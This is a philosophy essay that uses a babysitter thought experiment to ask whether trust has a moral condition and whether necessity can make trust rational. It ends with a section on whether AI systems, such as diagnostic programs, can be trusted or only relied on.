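A moralist could reply that a sitter who leaves a toddler alone to chat doesn't care enough about him, so her carelessness is itself a lack of goodwill. That may be true, but suppose instead that the only sitter available is kind and conscientious, and has told the father frankly that she has a condition that makes her fall asleep without warning. He gives her the same 0.6 chance of looking after the child well. Her will isn't at fault, yet he doesn't trust her to look after the child, and she isn't trustworthy in that matter. Bennett likewise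 says in *Demoralising Trust* that he would not trust "a well-meaning but incompetent babysitter".

Baier would agree that goodwill isn't enough to make a sitter trustworthy. The sitter who paints the nursery purple may have plenty of it, and for all she tells us, he paints well and the child is safe. His mistake is to take charge of something the parents never put in his care, although most people can pick up the cues that show where such limits lie. Baier compares him to a stranger who grabs a library user from behind to teach her to be more careful. The library user trusted the people around her with her peace and safety, not her education. Overstepping like this might be a failure of judgement or respect, but it needn't be a failure of goodwill.

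Baier also lists incompetence and negligence, alongside ill will, as ways of failing to meet trust, and says that we trust surgeons and plumbers to use their discretion "competently and nonmaliciously". Jones's 1996 definition also mentions competence. Both philosophers can therefore say that the father doesn't trust the sitter who falls asleep, but they reach that verdict through the requirement of competence, which isn't a moral requirement.

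The trustor probably also doesn't need to count on goodwill towards himself. Baier discusses parents who trust a child to a separated spouse. After a bitter divorce, the spouse may wish the other parent nothing but harm and still be devoted to the child. Baier could answer that neglecting the child would harm the parent, so goodwill in this one respect is enough. That seems fair, but goodwill then amounts to little more than a readiness to look after the child.

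### What the sitter ought to do

A moralist can give up goodwill and appeal to normative expectations instead. In *Trusting What Ought to Happen*, Tallant first proposes that one person trusts another to do something if and only if he believes she ought to do it and relies on her to do it. The careless sitter has accepted the job, so the father believes she ought to look after his child, and he relies on her to do so. By this definition he trusts her, and he would still trust her if he put her chance of giving good care at only 0.4. The "ought" condition doesn't distinguish the two sitters, because anyone who accepts the job ought to do it.

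Tallant himself rejects this first version because of a similar case. Elizabeth has ordered food for a work dinner, and her promotion may depend on it. A friend texts her that the caterers are sincere but hopelessly incompetent. It is too late to make other arrangements. She could still cancel the dinner, but she goes ahead and hopes, even though she firmly believes the food won't come in time. She relies on the caterers and thinks they ought to deliver, but she no longer trusts them to. Tallant also uses the case against Hawley, since Elizabeth recognises the caterers' commitment.

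Hawley accepts Holton's view that we can't rely on someone while believing outright that they will fail. So if Elizabeth believes this of the caterers, Hawley can answer that she isn't relying on them and therefore doesn't trust them. This answer doesn't work for the father. At 0.6 he doesn't believe that the sitter will fail, and even at 0.4 he would only think failure more likely than success. He recognises her commitment and relies on her to keep it, so by Hawley's definition he trusts her.

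Tallant drops reliance from his account to deal with the case of Elizabeth. The revised account requires the trustor to believe that the trustee ought to do the thing and *would* do it if called upon. The father believes this of the good sitter but not of the careless one. Kelsall makes a similar change to a commitment account, so the improvement doesn't depend on whether trust concerns obligations or commitments.

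Tallant also allows for non-moral kinds of "ought". When someone says that a ladder ought to take her weight, she is making a prediction. In his example, a man in a high-crime area spends his money on a holiday instead of replacing his rickety windows. The man relies on the windows to keep burglars out, but he doesn't trust them because he doesn't think that they ought to hold, in the predictive sense. The predictive "ought" excludes trust here because it involves an expectation about what will happen. Tallant needs his second condition for Elizabeth and the father because the moral "ought" involves no such expectation.

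Another of Tallant's cases can be explained by poor odds rather than by a missing obligation. Mark is nearly broke and bets all his remaining money on Ash, a runner who has sincerely committed himself to winning a race but has almost no chance. Mark recognises the commitment and relies on Ash, yet it would be far-fetched to say that he trusts him to win. Tallant's explanation is that Mark doesn't think Ash ought to win, in any sense of the word. But poor odds also explain why the father doesn't trust the careless sitter, and a missing obligation can't, because he thinks she ought to look after his child.

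Tallant's account of distrust has a stranger result. He holds that to distrust someone is to believe that she ought to do something and that it isn't clear whether she would. The father therefore distrusts the careless sitter at 0.6, but if he became certain that she would neglect the child, he would stop distrusting her and merely lack trust. Tallant accepts this because he thinks distrust involves an uneasy uncertainty. But few parents would deny that they distrust a sitter who they are certain would neglect their child.

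### Comparing the verdicts

Philosophers can disagree about whether Hawley's account is moralised because they disagree about what makes an obligation moral. Her account doesn't require a moral motive, and the commitments it covers can be trivial. But she accepts that commitments usually bring obligations with them, and Tallant treats her definition as an account of moral trust. According to *Demoralising Trust*, Nickel calls an obligation moral if it imposes a requirement and failing to meet it would warrant blame. The sitter's commitment meets that test, though Bennett thinks it debatable whether the test is good enough. Tallant describes moral obligations more strictly, as ones that only another moral obligation can override. The sitter's commitment to arrive at seven doesn't meet this stricter test, since a burst pipe at home would justify coming late. On either test, Hawley's definition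 still implies that the father trusts the careless sitter.

The table assumes that the careless sitter is fond of the child and that the father knows it.

| Account | What trust requires | Does he trust the careless sitter? | Does he trust the good sitter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple reliance | Relying on her as the best option | Yes | Yes |
| Baier, first definition | Accepting vulnerability to ill will that he doesn't expect | Yes | Yes |
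| Tallant, first version | Relying on her and believing that she ought to do it | Yes | Yes |
| Hawley | Relying on her to keep a commitment | Yes | Yes |
| Jones (1996) | Optimism about her goodwill and competence | No | Yes |
| Tallant, revised version | Believing that she ought to do it and would | No | Yes |
| Bennett | Depending on her, with confidence that a commitment will motivate her | No | Yes |

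The last three accounts separate the sitters correctly. Jones's has a moral condition, Bennett's has none, and Tallant's has one only when the "ought" is moral. All three require the trustor to be optimistic about how well the trustee will do. The accounts that imply trust in the careless sitter don't require this, though some of them also have a moral condition. So confidence and competence seem to explain the correct verdicts in this case.

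A moralist may object that confidence can itself be about something moral. On Nickel's theory, it is confidence that the sitter's moral obligation will motivate her. The father may well doubt this of a sitter who puts her phone calls first, but he doesn't doubt it of the sitter who falls asleep. Nickel offers his condition as necessary for trust, not sufficient, so he can add that the trustee must be competent, as Jones does. But a non-moralist can add the same condition.

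### Wronged or merely unlucky

The moralist has a better argument, which compares two cases. In one, a sitter spends an hour on the phone while the child burns himself on the stove. In the other, a tree comes through the roof and hurts the child. Both fathers relied on something that failed, and the second may have been more confident in his roof than the first was in his sitter. But the sitter wronged the first father, while the second was only unlucky. Confidence can't explain that difference, and the moralist thinks only a moral condition on trust can.

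But the father with the careless sitter never trusted her. She accepted the job, took his money and neglected his child. She could hardly defend herself by saying that he had expected no better. She also wronged the child, who may have had no opinion of her. Her conduct was wrong because she owed them both proper care. Even someone who holds the simple reliance account can say this, because it is a claim about her obligations, not about the father's attitude.

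The moralist might reply that anyone can be wronged, but only someone who trusts can be betrayed. Hieronymi (2008), in *The Reasons of Trust*, treats vulnerability to betrayal as a mark that distinguishes trust from mere reliance. But she allows that a person can decide to rely on someone while fully expecting to be betrayed. Kirton, in *Matters of Trust as Matters of Attachment Security*, gives the example of Yolanda, who strongly suspects that her partner Xavier is cheating on her. She finds out that he is, and despite her suspicion, he has betrayed her severely.

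These cases leave the moralist with a dilemma. If betrayal requires trust, and the careless sitter can betray the father, then he trusts her, which the critic thought absurd. If betrayal doesn't require trust, the moral character of betrayal doesn't show that trust has a moral condition. The moralist could deny that the sitter betrays the father, since Bennett distinguishes betrayal from culpable negligence. But the moralist would then need another case, such as a sitter who sells photographs of the child after the father had half expected her to.

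A moralist can keep the link between trust and betrayal and still get the right verdict on the careless sitter by adopting Hieronymi's purist notion of trust, which depends on belief. Hieronymi contrasts it with a liberal notion, on which a person trusts to the extent that she risks betrayal, so the father trusts the careless sitter a great deal because he has so much to lose. On the purist notion, if he doesn't believe that the sitter will do the job and she betrays him, her betrayal isn't a betrayal of *trust*. But the moralist's verdict then rests on how far the father believes in the sitter, not on the fact that he risks betrayal.

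Kirton also distinguishes feeling betrayed from being betrayed. He cites a navy veteran whose ship had sunk and who waited in the water for hours after rescuers had taken the officers off the lifeboats. The veteran knew that officers came first, but he was horrified to find that his own side thought him expendable. Kirton concludes that people can feel betrayed even when nobody has broken a commitment to them, and he traces the feeling to a need to matter to other people, individually or as a group. This might explain why the father would be more hurt if the careless sitter were his niece than if she were someone he had found on a noticeboard, although he trusted neither.

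The moralist has better evidence in cases like that of Kant's neighbours, where someone relies confidently on people who owe him nothing. A father might go out after his child's bedtime without telling his lodger, because she is always at home and would hear the child cry. If the lodger went to the cinema that night, he would have no grounds for complaint, and it is natural to say that he relied on her without trusting her, however confident he was. Either a moral condition or Hawley's commitment requirement could explain this. But the careless sitter has agreed to look after the child, so neither condition explains why the father doesn't trust her.

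## Whether necessity can make trust rational

According to step 4 of the babysitter argument, the father's trust is rational because hiring the sitter is his best option. Anyone who thinks trust involves more than reliance, such as confidence in the sitter or a willingness to stop checking, has to ask whether his need can make those further elements rational.

### Three ways of having no choice

People who say they had no choice may mean different things. Sometimes no alternative exists. Lloyd Carr, in *Trust: an analysis of some aspects*, describes an accident victim who is barely conscious and near death while an ambulance crew tries to stabilise her. She makes no decision about the crew, so Coleman's rule doesn't apply to her.

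More often, a person has alternatives, but they are worse. The father, for example, could stay at home, so his reliance on the sitter is a decision, and it can be sensible or foolish.

In other cases somebody has removed the alternatives. Suppose the sitter rang the ten other sitters that afternoon and told them, falsely, that the father had already found someone. Coleman's rule ignores why he has so few options. If staying at home would cost him 200, he should still hire her as long as her chance of giving good care is above 0.727. But her trick is evidence about her character, and if he finds out, he may lower his estimate from 0.85 to, say, 0.75. Hiring her is then worth 75 − 250 = −175, which is still better than losing 200. He is right to hire her even though he is also right to think less of her, so the trick works even if he discovers it. If his employer had caused the shortage by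 recruiting all the other sitters for a company nursery, he would have a grievance against the employer but no new reason to doubt the sitter.

### Whether trust requires a choice

*A Free Choice to Trust* starts from everyday reliance, such as getting on a bus, depositing a cheque or buying food from a street vendor. Onora O'Neill has suggested that we may often have no choice but to trust in such routine situations, and Philip Pettit has suggested that we "may have no option but to make [trust] manifest". The essay asks whether this is really trust, and its subtitle calls freedom of choice a "necessary requirement" in trust between people.

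O'Neill's remark is about trusting, whereas Pettit's is about showing trust. A commuter who boards the only bus behaves like someone who trusts the driver, even if he grips the rail and watches the road. One can therefore agree with Pettit that people sometimes can't avoid showing trust, and still doubt that they actually trust.

Other writers tie trust to having alternatives. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann held that nobody can place trust without a free choice. Gambetta's definition has a similar consequence, because it counts an estimate of someone's conduct as trust only if the estimate affects what the trustor does. The accident victim's opinion of the ambulance crew doesn't affect what she does, so on his definition she doesn't trust them. Carr sets aside "no choice" trust, if there is such a thing, because he wants to know when trust is a rational choice.

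These views are plausible about *placing* trust, which is an action, but less plausible about trust as an attitude. Suppose the victim recognises one of the crew as her sister, whose work she has admired for years, and is sure that her sister will do everything possible. It would be strange to say that she stopped trusting her sister when she could no longer refuse her help. People don't usually choose their beliefs either, so anyone who thinks that trust involves belief should expect much of it to be unchosen.

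*A Free Choice to Trust* asks whether we can trust "because we have no other option", which could mean either that we trust when we have no other option or that having no other option is our reason for trusting. The victim has no other option, but her reason for trusting her sister is her sister's skill and devotion. The father's reason for hiring the careless sitter is that he has no better option. Whether trust is possible in the victim's position has no bearing on whether the father's reason could ever be a reason for trust.

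### Hieronymi's argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that trust is often justified because something valuable will come of it, but that people may be unable to will themselves to trust without any evidence that the other person is trustworthy. Hieronymi makes a similar observation and argues from it that the usefulness, importance or necessity of trusting is not a reason *for which* one person trusts another to do something.

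Her argument depends on what it is to believe something for a reason. Someone who asks himself whether a claim is true, and finds the evidence for it convincing, thereby believes it. Full trust, in her view, includes the belief that the trustee will do what the trustor is trusting them to do. The father's need for a sitter bears on whether to hire this one and whether it would be good to trust her, but not on whether she will look after the child. If he finds his need a convincing reason, he decides to hire her, or perhaps wishes he could trust her, but he doesn't thereby believe that she will take good care of the child.

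Hieronymi illustrates the difference with a drama-class exercise that Holton had used to argue that trust doesn't require belief. One person stands in a circle of others, closes her eyes and falls backwards for them to catch her. If she hesitates but then concludes that they will catch her, she has what Hieronymi calls full-fledged trust. If she remains in doubt but lets herself fall anyway, perhaps because she thinks it will be good for the group, she is doing what Hieronymi calls *entrusting*, since she puts something valuable, her own body, in the others' hands. The father entrusts his child to the careless sitter in the same sense.

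The difference affects how a frightened person can deal with her fear. If she believes that the others will catch her, she can dismiss the fear as irrational and remind herself that people always catch one another in this game. If she is in doubt, the fear is reasonable, and she can only remind herself why falling is worth the risk. A father who starts to worry at work is in a similar position. He can think about the past two years if he has left his child with the good sitter, but if he has left the child with the careless one, he can only think about the job he would otherwise have lost. That explains why he is at work but doesn't ease his worry about the stairs.

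Hieronymi also discusses a case of necessity. She imagines telling someone a secret, which he then reveals. In one version she was sure he would keep it, and in the other she had doubts but told him for some other reason, perhaps because she had no better alternative. She thinks the betrayal is greater in the first version, because he has broken her faith in him as well as revealing the secret. In the second, she can console herself that she knew the risk and took it. She adds that a person may well feel somewhat distrusted if he knows that someone doubted him and told him a secret for other reasons. A sitter who overhears the father say that she was the only one free might feel the same.

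Hieronymi concludes that the more one must add reasons of this kind to one's confidence, the less one trusts. Trust therefore depends on how far the trustor has to rely on his need, which may differ from how great the need is. The father may need the good sitter desperately, but he would hire her even if he lost nothing by staying at home, so the need plays no part in justifying his decision. With the stranger from the noticeboard, his need has to make up for a shortfall of 65, and with the careless sitter, a shortfall of 340.

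These figures depend on what is at stake as well as on his doubts about each sitter, so they do not simply measure how far he is from trusting her. If the loss from failed care were only 500, hiring the stranger would be worth 85 − 75 = +10, and there would be no shortfall even though he would be just as unsure of her. Hieronymi's claim is therefore more plausible about his doubts than about how much his need has to contribute to the decision.

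Her argument depends on the premise that trust includes belief. On the liberal notion, which measures trust by the risk of betrayal, any reason for taking that risk is a reason for trusting. Necessity is then a reason for trusting, but so is a parent's wish to avoid another drive to the soccer field, if that is why the parent hands the car keys to a teenager. "I trusted him because I was tired of driving" sounds wrong, even though it may explain very well why the parent handed over the keys. This gives some support to Hieronymi's narrower notion, on which tiredness is a reason for doing something that is, for other reasons, trusting.

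### Deciding to trust

In an example devised by Holton, a shopkeeper learns that a man she has recently employed has just been in court and has a conviction for petty theft. Holton thinks she can decide whether to trust him with the till. *The Practical Rationality of Trust* uses the example to show that people can decide to trust, and that leaving the man in charge of the till can be an act of trust rather than mere reliance.

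One of Hieronymi's cases suggests how she might reply. A woman has agreed to meet a man for dinner, then learns that all his friends will be celebrating a promotion that evening at his favourite restaurant. She doubts that he will come, but she goes and waits for him. When he turns up and learns this, he is less impressed that she came than concerned that she doubted him. But if he had stood her up several times before, we would probably say that she had decided to trust him. Hieronymi thinks we would call it trust because entrusting is then the most he can reasonably expect. A man recently convicted of theft can't expect much more than that from his employer, which may be why "trust" sounds right for what the shopkeeper does.

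Holton may be right about the shopkeeper, but she doesn't have to give the man the till. She could take it herself and send him to the stockroom. Suppose instead that she is about to go into hospital, her other assistant has left, and the shop will close unless the new man takes over. If he knows all this, he can't infer from her decision that she thinks well of him. She may still trust him, but giving him the till no longer shows it. So the example supports the view that a person who is free to refuse can decide to trust, but it gives much less support to the view that need can make her trust.

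Deciding to trust someone is harder still when it means believing what she says. Holton thinks that if an accused friend insists she is innocent, one can decide to trust her and come to believe her as a result. Hieronymi replies that such a belief would be unstable, since a rational person gives up a belief once she recognises that its cause had nothing to do with its truth. Suppose the careless sitter tells the father that she no longer takes phone calls while working. He wants to believe her because his shift starts in half an hour. If he does believe her and notices that this is why, he has to look for a better reason or go back to doubting her.

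People may nevertheless act on reasons that have little to do with how the trustee will behave. In *Trust Versus Rationality*, Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer discuss economic games in which trusting another person means making oneself vulnerable to them. They think people may trust partly out of self-interest, but that the games suggest people also trust because they believe they *should*. The father might feel he should trust the stranger if she has already crossed town in the rain and sending her home would insult her. This added pressure may explain what he does, but it is no better a reason than a lost day's pay for thinking that she will watch the child.

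### Trust as a premise for planning

Frost-Arnold found the rational choice account of trust too limited. On her later account, trust requires only acceptance, which practical reasons can support. For example, a cook may plan a dinner assuming that all eight guests will come, even though one often cancels, because running out of food would be worse than having leftovers.

If this is trust, necessity can make it rational. A father whose work needs his full attention can't keep asking himself whether he should have left home. He is better off taking it as settled that the sitter will manage, and his reason for doing so need not be evidence about her. Hieronymi's argument doesn't apply to this kind of trust, because that argument is about belief.

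The question is how much the father should plan on that supposition. He has good reason to use it in planning his shift, but not in deciding whether to ring home at his break. On the figures used earlier, a call that catches one failure in three early enough to put things right was worth about 11 with the good sitter. With the careless sitter, the same call is worth

0.4 × 1/3 × 1,100 ≈ 147.

If he took her good care for granted in everything he did, he would skip the call and lose this benefit. So his need to concentrate supports accepting, for some purposes, that she will manage, while his doubts still give him reason to take precautions.

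If trust involves forgoing precautions, as Keren thinks, then the father has only part of what trust requires. Frost-Arnold's account does better when no precautions are available. If the father's phone is in a locker and none of his neighbours is at home, doubting the sitter achieves nothing until morning, and he may as well plan everything on the assumption that she will manage. This is probably the best case for step 4 that doesn't reduce trust to reliance, though it depends on the disputed claim that acceptance without belief is enough for trust.

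### When the sitter knows that he needs her

The parents who lend their unreliable son the car also act for a practical reason, but theirs depends on how their trust affects him. If being trusted makes him drive more carefully, the car is more likely to come back undamaged, so their reason for lending it also bears on whether he will look after it. The father's fear of losing his job doesn't bear on how the sitter will behave, at least while she knows nothing about it.

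Carr excludes such educational trust from his account because he doesn't regard it as authentic. Thomas Simpson (2023), in *Trust*, thinks trust takes several forms and that there are no strict rules about what counts as an instance of it. What we call the parents' attitude matters less for the father than whether he can use the same effect.

Victoria McGeer and Pettit describe how visibly relying on someone gives that person a reason to prove reliable. If the father tells the sitter that nobody else could come and that he would lose a day's pay without her, she knows he is counting on her and may take more care than she would on an ordinary evening. If he can foresee this, he has a reason to raise his estimate of her reliability before he leaves the house. The effect requires her to know that he is relying on her.

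Suppose that knowing she is needed raises the stranger's chance of giving good care from 0.85 to 0.92. Hiring her is then worth

0.92 × 100 − 0.08 × 1,000 = 92 − 80 = +12.

The probability that she will prove reliable is now above even the threshold of about 0.909 that applies when staying at home costs nothing. The father's need has made her worth hiring in a way that Coleman's rule alone could not, because it has changed the odds as well as his alternatives. A father who would only miss a film can't use the higher probability unless he lies to her about his plans.

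The effect has to be large to do this. To raise the sitter's chance to 0.92, it must prevent 7 of the 15 failures otherwise expected in a hundred evenings. If it prevented only 5, her chance would be 0.90, and hiring her would be worth −10. The careless sitter would remain well below the threshold even with the larger effect. If it prevented the same proportion of her failures, her chance would rise from 0.6 to about 0.79, and hiring her would be worth about −135 instead of −340. Avoiding the loss of a day's pay would then be a good enough reason to hire her, but the father would still have little reason for confidence.

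This mechanism is compatible with Hieronymi's argument. She tentatively suggests that people come to believe someone will do as they hope by relying on that person's reasons, perhaps above all the reason their own reliance provides. They must also assume that the person is competent and means well. On this view, the father's need can be a reason for the *sitter* to take care, and his belief that she will respond to it can support his trust. The need is still not his reason for trusting her, because it would give him no confidence in a sitter who didn't care about it.

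Hieronymi would add that the father isn't yet trusting the sitter if he merely calculates how likely she is to respond, as though she were a good thermometer. The calculation above treats her this way. It can show that confidence in her would be reasonable, but a father who relied on her only because of it would not yet trust her in Hieronymi's sense.

The sitter's response also depends on her motive and on what she thinks the father's choice shows. If she knows that all the other sitters were busy, his choice is no sign that he thinks well of her. A sitter who mainly wants to live up to his good opinion then has less to live up to, while one who doesn't want to let down someone in difficulty has more reason to try hard. The parents who lend the car don't face this problem, since their son knows they could have refused.

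### When need invites exploitation

A sitter who knows that the father can't replace her is like the owner of the only garage in the valley. She can come late or spend the evening on her phone, and he will still have to call her again next week. Simpson's book supports both possibilities. He argues that trust can be more stable than threats or deceit, because someone who accepts it thinks she has a reason to be trustworthy that changes in circumstances don't easily override. But he also says that trust is unstable when betrayal is attractive and would do the trusted person little harm, or when she has a weak character or is easily tempted.

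Suppose that some sitters respond to the father's need by taking more care, so that their chance of giving good care rises to 0.92, while others take advantage of it, so that theirs falls to 0.70. Hiring one of the others is worth 70 − 300 = −230, which is worse than losing the day's pay. If he can't tell which kind of sitter he has found, telling her about his shift improves the average only if more than 68% of sitters respond well:

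0.70 + 0.22q > 0.85, so q > 0.15 / 0.22 ≈ 0.68,

where q is the proportion who respond well. For the average to pass the threshold of 0.909, about 95% of them would have to respond well. McGeer and Pettit's mechanism is therefore most useful to a father who already knows something good about the sitter. If he has only a number from a noticeboard, he may do better to keep quiet about how much he needs her.

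He can sometimes tell in advance whether reminding a sitter of his need will make her more careful. The sitter who lied to put off her ten rivals has already taken advantage of that need once, so he has less reason to expect the reminder to work on her.

Exploitation doesn't always affect the quality of the care. A sitter who knows that she is the only one free might look after the child well and charge three times her usual rate. The father would have good reason to trust her with his child and to resent her bill. The higher price makes hiring her less worthwhile to him, but it need not change how well he expects her to look after the child.

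### Wishful confidence

Need can also affect the father's judgement. He wants the evening to go well, and it is unpleasant to leave a child with someone he doubts. Suppose he persuades himself that the careless sitter's chance of giving good care is 0.75, when the evidence supports only 0.6. If staying at home is worth −200 to him, he will hire her, because 0.75 is above the threshold of 0.727. On the evidence, hiring her is worth −340, so his optimism leads him to choose an option worth 140 less than staying at home. He is also less likely to ring home, though a call would be especially useful with this sitter.

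Hieronymi describes people who attempt the opposite. After deciding to rely on someone, they tell themselves that she will probably let them down, so that it will hurt less if she does. Hieronymi thinks this usually fails, because wanting to avoid the pain of betrayal gives them no reason to believe that betrayal is coming. The same argument suggests that a father who knowingly tries to think better of the sitter will also fail. He is more likely to succeed without noticing, because a belief produced by his need becomes unstable only when he recognises where it came from, and he has little incentive to investigate that when he has to get to work.

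He can check by imagining that a friend asks whether to hire the same sitter. If he would put the chance of good care at 0.6 for the friend and 0.75 for himself, he should be able to explain the difference. Perhaps the sitter is fond of his child, or has taken more care in the past when he really needed her. If he can't explain it, the extra 0.15 probably comes from his need.

### When reliance, confidence or both are rational

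Carr distinguishes whether to trust someone from how much to trust her. Trusting her can be rational because it is the best option, but the degree of trust is rational only if it matches the strength of the trustor's evidence that she is trustworthy. So the father may be right to hire the careless sitter but wrong to be confident in her. Trusting too little is also a mistake. In one of Carr's examples, Jack sensibly lets a computer-guided laser operate on his eyes, but he trusts it less than he should and has needless nightmares as the surgery approaches. A father who spends the evening worrying about the good sitter makes a similar mistake.

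Carr also holds that the trustor needs stronger evidence the more risk she takes on and the more freedom the trustee has to let her down, especially when the stakes are high. This is compatible with Coleman's rule, on which the father needs a lower chance of good care to leave the child with the sitter as his alternatives get worse, because Carr's requirement limits how much he should trust her when he does. The two would conflict only if trusting the sitter were no more than leaving the child with her.

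In the table, "confidence" means confidence that the sitter will look after the child well, and each estimate is the one the father's evidence supports.

| Sitter and circumstances | Chance of good care | Is it rational to rely on her? | Is it rational to be confident in her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good sitter, and he would only miss a film | 0.97 | Yes | Yes |
| Good sitter, but the child's equally capable grandmother offers to come for nothing | 0.97 | No, he should ask the grandmother | Yes |
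| Careless sitter, and he would lose his job | 0.6 | Yes | No |
| Careless sitter, and he would only miss a film | 0.6 | No | No |
| Stranger, and he would lose a day's pay | 0.85 | Yes | To some extent |
| Stranger whom he knows to take more care when someone needs her, and he would lose a day's pay | 0.92 | Yes | More than at 0.85 |

Relying on someone is rational when no other option is better, given the odds and the stakes, while confidence in that person is rational when the evidence about them supports it. The father's need always affects what his options are worth, but it affects the evidence only if it changes what the sitter is likely to do. So step 4 fails as a general rule about trust that includes confidence, although the father's need can sometimes help make both his reliance and his confidence rational.

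Simpson reaches a similar view about the evidence by asking why trust is valuable. His main thesis is that trust should *normally* follow the evidence, but he recognises a kind of trust that goes beyond it and can matter to a relationship. This exception might apply to a father whose sitter is his younger sister, who once neglected a child and has been trying to win back the family's trust ever since. He might decide not to ring home because the call would hurt her, and his reason would then be their relationship, not the lack of other sitters. His child would still bear most of the risk, however, and a relationship between two adults seems a poor reason to expose a toddler to it.

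## Trust in AI systems without a moral condition

Parents can trust a babysitter, even a careless one they shouldn't trust, but philosophers disagree about whether anyone can trust an AI system. If trust requires goodwill or moral responsibility in the trustee, people can rely on present systems but can't trust them, because the systems have neither. If trust has no moral condition, a doctor may well be able to trust a program that reads X-rays. But a theory that allows this still has to explain why relying on the program only because her hospital has no other doesn't amount to trusting it.

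The word "trustworthy" matters in practice because public bodies have adopted it. In 2019 the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published guidelines for "trustworthy AI". *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) notes that the group applied the term to the technology itself as well as to the people and organisations behind it, while admitting that people don't usually call machines trustworthy. Ryan accepts that we can trust those people, and perhaps the organisations, but denies that we can trust the technology.

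### Ryan's argument

Ryan sorts theories of trust into rational, affective and normative ones, and his argument runs roughly as follows.

1. On all three kinds of theory, the trustor is confident that the trustee will do something, believes that the trustee is competent to do it, and is vulnerable to what the trustee does.
2. Affective theories add that the trustee acts from goodwill. Normative theories add that the trustee has a commitment to the trustor and is open to blame for breaking it. On both, a failure can be a betrayal.
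3. An AI system can meet the conditions in step 1.
4. It can't act from goodwill, because it feels nothing and nothing matters to it.
5. It isn't open to blame, because it isn't morally responsible for what it does.
6. Rational theories require only the conditions in step 1, since they attach no importance to motive. But what they describe is reliance, not trust.
7. So nobody can trust an AI system. Nor can an AI system be trustworthy, because only something that people can trust can be worthy of trust.

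Ryan limits the argument to narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks. Many current systems do a much wider range of work, but steps 4 and 5 depend on feeling and responsibility, not on the number of tasks.

Anyone who wants a theory of trust without a moral condition has to resist step 6. Ryan supports the step with Onora O'Neill's point that competent people with the same evidence should agree on how reliable something is, but may still differ over whether to trust it. Former enemies who sign a peace treaty, for instance, trust each other despite a poor record. Ryan also appeals to the difference between disappointment and betrayal, using a case from the philosopher Herman Tavani. Tavani imagines that his wife has to get to hospital and the robot driving their car will not drive through a red light. He feels let down, but concedes that it would be unfair to accuse the robot of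 betrayal, since its programming left it no alternative.

These cases show that rational theories leave out something that matters between people, but not that rational trust is only reliance. Ryan's first step requires confidence and a belief in the trustee's competence, and reliance in Holton's sense requires neither. The father relies on the careless sitter without being confident in her. Ryan says he couldn't trust a friend to climb Everest with him if he had no confidence that the friend would do it, and this judgement doesn't depend on the friend's motives. So rational theories, as Ryan sets them out, can use the first reply to the babysitter objection, that the father relies on the sitter without trusting her.

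Ryan can also use the first reply, though less firmly than one might expect, because he treats the conditions as matters of degree and allows that someone may trust a partner who has been unfaithful before, even with little confidence in her. He can certainly use the second reply, that being chosen doesn't make the sitter trustworthy, because he holds that people may be worthy of trust even if no one trusts them.

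Ryan also opposes calling AI trustworthy because he fears it would make it easier for manufacturers to escape blame. If a self-driving car crashes because of a fault in its decision-making, the manufacturer shouldn't be able to say that the car acted on its own. This worry is reasonable, but we can trust a car without thinking that it is to blame for a crash. Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, describes a proposal by Philip Nickel that separates trusting a system from blaming it. On Nickel's account, a doctor trusts a diagnostic system if she gives it discretion over something valuable because she expects it to serve its purpose and thinks that it ought to. If it fails, she blames its designers. Viehoff still counts this as a partly moral account. It also supports the first reply, since the father gives the careless sitter discretion over his child because of his job, not because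 he expects her to take good care of the child.

### Reliance without monitoring

*In AI We Trust Incrementally* (Ferrario, Loi and Viganò 2019) develops an account of trust that applies to both people and machines. Its most basic form is simple trust. In the definition Viehoff quotes, someone has simple trust in a system if she is willing to rely on it for some goal and plans to do so without deliberately gathering or processing further information about whether it can achieve that goal. A doctor who reads the program's result and moves on to the next patient has simple trust in it, unlike one who looks up its error rate every time.

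On this account, trust requires more than reliance, but the added condition isn't moral. The account also correctly implies that the father who leaves his child with the careless sitter and rings home at every break doesn't trust her, because he is gathering information.

The definition does less well if the father's phone is in a locker. He then plans to rely on the babysitter without learning anything more, because he can't, and the definition seems to imply that he trusts her. It would also seem to imply that a patient trusts the program that read her scan if she has no means of checking it. Keren's theory avoids this result because it makes trust depend on why the trustor doesn't check. Ferrario and colleagues could say that simple trust requires a willingness not to check, which the father lacks, but that willingness needs an explanation, and the obvious one is that the trustor thinks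 well of the trustee.

Ferrario and Loi (2022) move in this direction for medical AI. They keep the idea that trust means relying with little or no monitoring, and add that a doctor's belief in the system's trustworthiness should depend on whether the system really is trustworthy. A doctor who stopped checking because of a glossy brochure would fail this requirement, since she would have believed in the system however bad it was. The father in the locker room doesn't believe the careless sitter is trustworthy, so he has no belief that could meet the requirement. Because the requirement separates the system's actual trustworthiness from the doctor's belief in it, it also allows for the second reply.

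A more recent version gives up part of the first reply. Ferrario (2025), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, treats trust as a property of reliance that comes in degrees, so all reliance involves some trust. His example is Bob, a lung specialist who uses an AI system to look for signs of COVID-19 in X-rays. Bob relies on the system appropriately, meaning he follows its predictions when they are right and his own judgement when they are wrong. His colleagues do this equally well, but Bob puts far more effort into it. He studies the documentation, interrupts other doctors for second opinions, and gets a data engineer to build him a special interface. For Ferrario, trust is a measure of how efficient reliance is, so Bob trusts the system less than his colleagues.

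By this standard the father does trust the careless sitter, though presumably not much, since he keeps ringing. A non-moralist might settle for that. But Ferrario also holds that trust increases with the expected gain, other things being equal, and this brings back the original problem if we measure the gain against the father's next best alternative, as Coleman does. Hiring the careless sitter is worth −340, and losing his job would cost the father 500, so he gains

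−340 − (−500) = 160.

A father who hires the good sitter and would otherwise only miss a film gains 67. If both fathers ring home equally often, the one who needs the careless sitter would trust her more than the other trusts the good sitter. Ferrario could avoid this result by leaving alternatives out of the calculation, so that the careless sitter's value stays at −340 however much the father needs her. He could also let trust depend on confidence and monitoring alone.

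The second reply does not raise this problem for him. He identifies an AI system's trustworthiness with its objective capabilities, such as accuracy, safety and robustness, which do not depend on how many systems a hospital has.

### Obligations that come from functions

Kelp and Simion analyse trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations. They argue that a machine's functions are enough to settle what it ought to do. This is their answer to the worry that the analysis seems ill-suited to machines, which don't make promises or accept jobs.

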